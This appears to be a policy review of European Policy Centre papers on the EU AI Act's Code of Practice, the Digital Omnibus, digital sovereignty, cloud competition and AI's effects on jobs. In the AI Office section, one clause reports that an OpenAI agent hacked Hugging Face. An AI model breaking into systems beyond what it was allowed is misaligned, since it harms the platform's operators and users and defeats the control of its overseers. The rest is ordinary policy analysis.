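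The final chapter keeps whistleblower protection in a weaker form. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about a protection policy each year and not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. Examples are easier to ignore than commitments, so the recommendation still makes sense. The chapter's chairs thought existing legal protection was too limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

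The praise for ending the ranking of risks seems mistaken. An appendix to the European Commission's chapter still singles out four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must always assess these four, but must assess other risks only if their own analysis identifies them as systemic. Discrimination is already among the examples companies have to consider, and "discriminatory bias" is a listed source of risk. Torchio and Goodger would have had a better case if they had asked for discrimination to be added to the four.

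They were right to welcome outside evaluation, but the requirement has more exceptions than the one they mention. A model can skip outside evaluation if it's as safe as one that has already been through the process. They reasonably expect this to matter little, because companies want each new model to be more capable than the last. But a company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. That exception could matter more, since few people have the skills to do this work.

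The copyright analysis is the least reliable part of the brief. Torchio and Goodger write that the Code reverses the burden of proof, so that companies have to show they had the right to use material, and that its measures cover third-party datasets. But according to the final *Copyright Chapter*, the Code does not affect how courts apply copyright law, and Slaughter and May found that the drafters had deleted the measure on data that a company hadn't crawled itself. That deletion is the best evidence for the brief's own complaint about web crawling, and the brief misses it. COMMUNIA, a digital rights association, had made the same complaint six months earlier in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025). Restoring the deleted measure would probably achieve more than adding rules on connected devices.

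Torchio and Goodger also describe a series of concessions to industry late in the drafting. That's only partly right on copyright, where Slaughter and May found that many of the final changes favoured rights holders. One change replaced a promise of best efforts to keep crawlers away from known piracy sites with a firm commitment. Torchio and Goodger cite evidence that industry had privileged access to meetings and that the Commission became less open around the third draft, yet they conclude that the Commission mostly managed the drafting "skilfully". That's a gentle verdict on the EPC's largest funder, although nothing shows that the money affected it.

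### Did the Code go too far?

Some critics had the opposite objection, that the drafters were adding duties lawmakers had never adopted. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The legal scholar Martin Ebers had warned of overreach in April 2025. The first draft, for example, called for independent experts to test risky models before release, and The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the AI Act didn't provide for such audits.

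Torchio and Goodger give this view only one sentence and a footnote, which is too little. They themselves describe codes of practice as adding new, non-binding rules to EU law, which is more or less what the critics were complaining about. A reasonable answer is that the AI Act's duties are too vague to follow without guidance and that companies are free to comply in another way. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, called the Code a necessary step because the duties are so vague. But a company that declines to sign gives up the simpler route, so the choice isn't entirely free.

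The brief leaves out a related problem that the chairs raised. They wrote the safety chapter for a handful of companies developing the most advanced models, but expected hundreds of models to pass the computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or makes it easier to contest, rules meant for the most advanced models will also apply to many ordinary ones, and the criticism that the rules overreach will be harder to dismiss.

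### Two views of extreme risk

The 2025 brief takes extreme risks much more seriously than the 2023 commentary on Big Tech did. Torchio and Goodger warn that people could use AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that regulators might discover a new danger too late. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can worry about weapons and still find talk of human extinction far-fetched. They have no author in common. Riekeles alone had been more alarmed in April 2023, writing that the stakes for the human race "could not be higher" and citing an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

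The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, organised that letter. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from the institute and from Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, for "valuable contributions" to their brief, but don't say what these were. Such groups want changes like oversight before release, so their advice may have shaped that part, but the Code's chairs had separately called for better whistleblower protection and more staff. The emphasis most likely changed because the EPC has no single position on AI risk and its papers reflect the views of whoever writes and advises on them.

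### The Digital Omnibus and AI literacy

Companies were already pressing for a pause in the AI Act when the brief appeared. Torchio and Goodger reported that the Commission had considered a pause only as a fallback if technical standards ran into trouble. Two months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that delayed and simplified parts of the law. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July.

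The omnibus moved the deadline for most high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models kept their date, and Euronews reported that they became enforceable on 2 August (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

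The omnibus also affected AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff had enough of it. The Commission wanted to replace this duty with a request that the Commission and national governments encourage literacy. Goodger objected in the March 2026 op-ed, giving examples of what happens when people use AI they don't understand. In the Netherlands, a government model wrongly flagged over 30,000 childcare benefit cases. Amsterdam later built a more careful welfare system but had to abandon it after audits during a pilot found new problems.

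These examples support a literacy duty less than they seem to. Audits caught the problem in Amsterdam, so that case mainly supports audits. Goodger also mentions people using the chatbot Grok to "nudify" pictures of women and children, but those users knew what they were doing, and training wouldn't have stopped them. Lawmakers used the omnibus to ban such tools directly, and the ban applies from December 2026. A literacy duty is more useful for ordinary mistakes at work, such as trusting a chatbot's answer without checking it.

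Goodger got much of what the op-ed asked for. Parliament rejected the Commission's plan on 26 March, and the final law keeps a binding duty on companies, though a softer one than before. Companies must take measures to support their staff's literacy, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that nobody has to reach a particular level. The op-ed probably made little difference by itself, because it came out just over three weeks before Parliament's vote and other civil society groups were making the same case.

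### The AI Office and the next version of the Code

The AI Office gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, and order recalls. The brief's request for more staff has had less success. Torchio and Goodger had cited Britain's AI Security Institute, with 250 employees, as an example, and the Code's chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

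The brief's recommendations on the Code's content depend on the Code's next review, which Torchio and Goodger expected by 2027 at the latest. The chairs wanted regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. The omnibus adjusted the framework for codes of practice. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission now helps to produce codes and judges whether they are adequate, and can impose common rules only if a code is inadequate. This clarifies the Commission's role but falls well short of the drafting procedures the brief asked for. If the review introduces reports before release, the evaluation unit will probably need to be much larger to use them well.

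## Digital sovereignty, competitiveness and work

Europeans rely heavily on digital services from abroad. During the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020, they worked and studied through Zoom, Gmail and Amazon's cloud, and had few alternatives if one of these failed. That December, *Digital sovereignty for growth, rules and cooperation* (Aktoudianakis, 2020) set out what the EU should do about this dependence. It came from a joint EPC project with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

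Aktoudianakis uses Mario Draghi's definition of sovereignty as "the ability to control outcomes" and meet people's fundamental needs. For technology, this means that the EU sets its own priorities and has the means to achieve them. It doesn't require making everything in Europe, and Aktoudianakis rejects long-term independence as a goal. The definition is sensible but too loose to determine when the EU has enough sovereignty.

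The strategy has three pillars, called "brace", "empower" and "engage". Bracing means finding and reducing the EU's dependencies, above all in cloud computing, where companies rent storage and processing power. Amazon had 45% of the world market and Microsoft 18%. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever it is stored, so keeping it on servers in Europe wouldn't fully solve the problem.

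Empowering means removing barriers between national digital markets, training workers and spending more on research. Aktoudianakis also wanted large platforms to share data with smaller competitors and independent researchers, and small companies working on AI to have easier access to data. Engaging means working with other countries on taxes, data transfers and AI, perhaps through an EU technology envoy.

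Aktoudianakis opposed banning the Chinese company Huawei from 5G mobile networks, arguing that European suppliers would become less competitive without it. Aktoudianakis also warned that strict checks on AI could discourage small companies and tempt regulators to keep foreign rivals out. Five years later, by contrast, EPC analysts were asking for tighter rules on AI models.

The paper presented Gaia-X as the main hope for the cloud. This Franco-German project was supposed to offer an alternative to American providers by early 2021, but it ended up mostly writing standards for sharing data, with American companies among its members. In 2026 Amazon and Microsoft were still the two largest cloud providers in the EU.

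### The economists' objection

Bauer and Erixon argued against sovereignty policies in *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*, published seven months before the EPC paper. Both work at ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade. They argue that most of the gains from a new technology go to the places that use it, so Europe loses if it makes foreign services harder to get. Governments could also waste money building worse European versions of world-class services. Smaller open economies would suffer most, because France and Germany have more industry of their own to promote. Europe will need foreign technology more as its share of the world economy shrinks, which may fall to about 9% by 2050.

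The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large American technology companies, supported the study. That's a reason for caution, but the study's point about users is good, and Aktoudianakis cites it and also dislikes protectionism. Aktoudianakis differs from Bauer and Erixon mostly on how far the EU should go. Aktoudianakis wanted the EU to consider loosening its limits on state support for companies, and gave no estimate of what a European cloud would cost. Bauer and Erixon assume the US will remain a dependable partner, which was safer to assume in 2020 than in 2025.

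### Money, chips, skills and 27 strategies

By June 2024 the EPC had shifted its attention from data to AI. In *Going beyond the AI Act*, which came out of the Google-supported project, Grossi and colleagues argued that the AI Act did little for Europe's competitiveness and that the EU had four main weaknesses.

The first was money. The EU had set aside €2.1 billion for AI research and development under its 2021–2027 Digital Europe programme, plus €665 million from other funds, while the US government spent $3.2 billion in 2023 alone. The US also had 70% of private AI investment worldwide that year. The public figures aren't really comparable, since the EU figure covers seven years but leaves out spending by national governments. The gap in private investment is more serious, and Grossi and colleagues blame it partly on the EU's failure to finish its Capital Markets Union, a ten-year-old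 plan to let savings and investment move freely between member states.

Europe also depended on foreign chips and cloud services. No European company made AI processors that could compete with Nvidia's, and European developers mostly rented computing power from non-European companies. Many of Europe's scientists and engineers left for the US, and 62% of companies had trouble hiring computing specialists in 2021.

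The member states had 27 separate AI strategies, which Grossi and colleagues thought turned competitiveness into a contest between EU countries. They are probably right that this duplicates research, but some of the variety makes sense, since countries with very different levels of AI use may reasonably want different plans. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper, 2026) reported that under 5% of companies in Romania used AI, compared with over 40% in Denmark.

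The diagnosis has held up better than the recommendations. Several of the 13 are simply requests for more money from existing programmes, including an EU budget that was already halfway through its term.

### Could rules for model providers help European firms?

The brief's most original argument is that the AI Act could make Europe more competitive. Most European companies will build products on large models from outside the EU. If the law puts duties on the companies that make those models, much of the cost of compliance falls on companies outside Europe, and the smaller European companies that use the models have less to do to comply.

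This argument has some merit, because a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can't assess the tool properly without information about the model that only its provider has. The Digital Omnibus has since moved the law in the direction Grossi and colleagues wanted, at least for a while, by delaying most duties on high-risk uses but not those on model providers.

But providers can pass their costs on through higher prices, or keep products out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld from Europe a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable EU regulation. Upstream duties also apply to European developers such as Mistral, which is why France and Germany opposed them in 2023. Grossi and colleagues offer no figures for these effects, and nobody seems to have shown that the rules have made European firms more competitive. The argument is more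 convincing as a defence of how the AI Act divides responsibility than as an industrial policy.

### Small language models

Grossi and colleagues thought Europe should stop chasing the US and China and specialise in small language models, which need less computing power, data and money than the largest models. Europe could use its many languages to become good at building small models, then offer that expertise to other countries that want a local alternative to American and Chinese models.

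Small models are useful when a company wants to run AI cheaply or keep data on its own machines, but big companies were already developing them when the brief was written. The brief itself cited Microsoft's announcement of a small model, Phi-3, as evidence that they were promising. Google and the Chinese company Alibaba have also released small models, and the largest models can already handle most European languages well. Europe's advantage is therefore limited to languages and specialist fields that the big companies neglect, which is worth some research money but won't support a whole industry.

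Europe's overall position has not improved much since the brief. In late 2026 American companies made the strongest models, and Chinese companies made the best models that anyone can download and run. The EPC's Brussels Economic Security Forum no longer recommends a niche. Its *2025/2026 Cycle* warns of growing dependence on foreign AI and chips and calls for an "investment-driven technology revival agenda".

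### A European cloud and the DMA

The brief recommends that the EU invest in a "fully European cloud initiative" but doesn't specify who would run it, what it would cost or why it would do better than Gaia-X. Its other cloud proposal, extending the DMA to foreign cloud providers and possibly to AI providers, is more practical.

The DMA already covered cloud computing, so the EU didn't need to change the law. But the DMA's tests of size are a poor fit for services that mostly sell to businesses. In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers anyway. According to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), neither service met the numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on their importance in the market.

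Designating Microsoft and AWS as gatekeepers would let the Commission make them unbundle services and ensure that those services work with competitors' products, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. This could make it easier for customers to switch to a European provider, but it wouldn't give that provider the money or data centres to compete. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a final decision for that month.

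This is close to what the brief proposed, but a rule for all foreign cloud providers would have covered Google, while the Commission's cases cover only Google's two larger rivals. Google could gain from these cases, and in 2024 it had complained to the Commission about Microsoft's cloud licences. Because the brief recommended a broader rule, this isn't evidence of a favour to the sponsor, but the proposal turned out to be less of a burden on Google than it first looked.

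The proposal on AI providers has made less progress. The DMA has no category for AI models, although the Commission can apply the law to some AI products through the categories for search engines and virtual assistants. Adding a category for models would be hard to justify while several leading companies still compete and none is clearly difficult for customers to avoid.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

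The Commission published its own answer to these weaknesses, the AI Continent Action Plan, in April 2025. Its five parts were computing infrastructure, data, use of AI by industry and government, skills, and simpler compliance with the AI Act. *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan* (Torchio, 2025) called it "a step in the right direction" but too broad for its funding. Only 10% of the €200 billion in the plan's main investment scheme was new funding, intended for "gigafactories", or very large computing centres for AI. The rest would come from existing digital funds and partnerships with companies.

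That criticism looks fair. The EU is providing €20 billion in new funding, while Goodger and colleagues put the big technology companies' planned spending on data centres at almost €600 billion for 2026 alone. The new funding is too little to make Europe the "leading AI continent" the Commission promised, although the EU can give researchers and start-ups useful access to computing power without matching the companies' spending.

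Torchio also doubted the Commission's commitment to enforcing the AI Act and feared that "simplification" would turn into deregulation. That fear was partly right. Seven months later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delayed and softened only part of the law.

### Living with dependence

Contributors to the EPC's publications have since become more doubtful that Europe can stop relying on foreign technology. In the EPC's *Brussels Economic Security Review* (May 2026), Bart Hogeveen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that only the US and China can seriously pursue technological autonomy, and that other countries should decide which dependencies are dangerous. For Hogeveen, the main question is whether a hostile government could take control of a system, which depends only partly on the supplier's nationality. He argues that identity systems, military command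 networks and essential utilities need tight control, while other services can safely use foreign technology if there are backups and proper oversight.

Hogeveen thinks Western countries were right to exclude Chinese companies from 5G, which Aktoudianakis had advised against, but that bans only work when a government can identify the risky part, enforce the ban and find a replacement. Cloud services don't meet these conditions because they combine chips, software and engineers from many countries. Hogeveen also writes that after Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the systems that coped best were spread across many places, and national control mattered less. The essay gives no source for this, but if it's true, a single European cloud could be less resilient than several foreign ones.

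In the same issue, Riekeles and Folkman write more about leverage than autonomy. They cite a count of 67 critical products for which the US gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU, and 41 for which China does. One of their examples is ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for machines that make advanced chips. This corrects an omission in the 2024 brief, which described Europe's dependence on Nvidia without mentioning that Nvidia also depends on Europe. The leverage would be painful to use, because European companies need those chips too and ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts.

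### Will AI replace workers or help them?

The EPC's research on jobs has become more pessimistic since 2024. In *AI and the future of work*, Grossi, Técourt and Torchio (2024) concluded that generative AI was more likely to help people with their tasks ("augmentation") than to replace them ("automation"), and was unlikely to cause large job losses soon. They also expected "platformisation", in which more people would do insecure gig work such as labelling data for AI systems. Freelance writers and designers were already losing work and income.

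They based this on published research and a closed roundtable with unions, employers, academics and officials. They attributed the lack of job losses partly to how few companies used AI, but their figure of 42% came from a survey published in 2020. Eurostat's figure for 2025 was only 20%. If adoption was even lower than they thought, the absence of job losses in 2024 was weak evidence of what would happen once companies used AI widely.

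By July 2025, *AI’s impact on Europe’s job market* (Pozzi, Kuiper and Valetto, 2025) was predicting "significant disruption" and calling for an "AI Social Compact". The March 2026 brief by Goodger and colleagues then tried to identify the workers most at risk. It used 2024 survey data, with 700,000 observations covering every EU country except Hungary, to score each occupation on exposure (how many of its tasks AI could do) and complementarity (how far AI is likely to assist the worker instead of taking over). Workers with high exposure are likely to benefit if their complementarity is also high, and to suffer if it is low.

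About two-thirds of workers in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Denmark are in highly exposed jobs, compared with fewer than half in Romania, Bulgaria and Croatia. Denmark, Belgium and Sweden have more workers likely to benefit. Greece and Italy look worst, with 34% and 32% of workers likely to suffer and 19% likely to benefit. Women face more harmful exposure than men because more of them do clerical work, while people with degrees and high incomes are most likely to gain.

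In these shares, "high" and "low" mean above and below the EU average, so the 34% in Greece is not a forecast of job losses. Even if AI helped nearly everyone, some workers would still be worse placed than average. The brief therefore shows which workers are worse placed than others, but not whether AI will replace more jobs than it improves, so it doesn't overturn the 2024 finding.

Goodger and colleagues recommend that the EU:

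- put rules on AI at work into the planned Quality Jobs Act, including wider risk assessments by employers
- collect data every quarter on how AI affects jobs, pay and training
- focus training on mid-career workers, while protecting apprenticeships and other routes into work
- promote "hybrid intelligence", a mix of AI skills, specialist knowledge and human abilities
- direct part of the next EU budget to regions that are poorly prepared for AI
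- test whether welfare systems could cope with falling tax revenue and higher unemployment
- encourage agreements between employers and workers on how to introduce AI

The case for testing welfare systems relies on a fear that middle earners, who pay much of Europe's income tax, will lose out. The brief's data offers little support for this fear. The bottom 60% of earners have below-average exposure to AI, and the top earners are both the most exposed and the best protected. Testing is still cheap and sensible, since AI may soon do work that the exposure scores treat as safe.

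The focus on mid-career workers is also debatable. Goodger and colleagues found that people aged 25 to 44 were the most exposed but also the best placed to benefit, and they reasoned that younger people could retrain more easily. But in the employment studies they cite, the clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), found that young Americans' employment in the most exposed fields had stagnated since late 2024. According to Goodger and colleagues, nobody had yet seen a comparable effect on mid-career or older workers.

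Young Europeans could be hit in the same way. Goodger and colleagues expected strong collective bargaining to protect people who already had jobs, so companies would cut hiring before they cut staff. The European evidence in the brief can't yet confirm this. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, which the brief cites, found that AI may raise European firms' productivity by 4% on average, with no short-term effect on employment. Data from the US and Denmark also showed no clear link between exposure to AI and total employment. However, hiring of young people could fall without showing up in these totals.

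Estimates of who is at risk also vary with the method. Krzakala (2026) combined exposure with how much workers use digital skills, and estimated that 14% of the EU workforce is at risk. That group includes many teachers, 92% of whom have degrees, although Goodger and colleagues found that highly educated workers were the most likely to benefit. Valetto, who co-wrote the brief, was fairly calm in The Parliament Magazine's *Can Europe's social model survive AI?*, suggesting that the EU had made no "huge proposals" because Europe was less exposed than the US. Because there is so much disagreement about who will lose work, the request for quarterly data is probably the brief's best recommendation. The data would also show whether training money should go to mid-career workers or to people looking for their first job.
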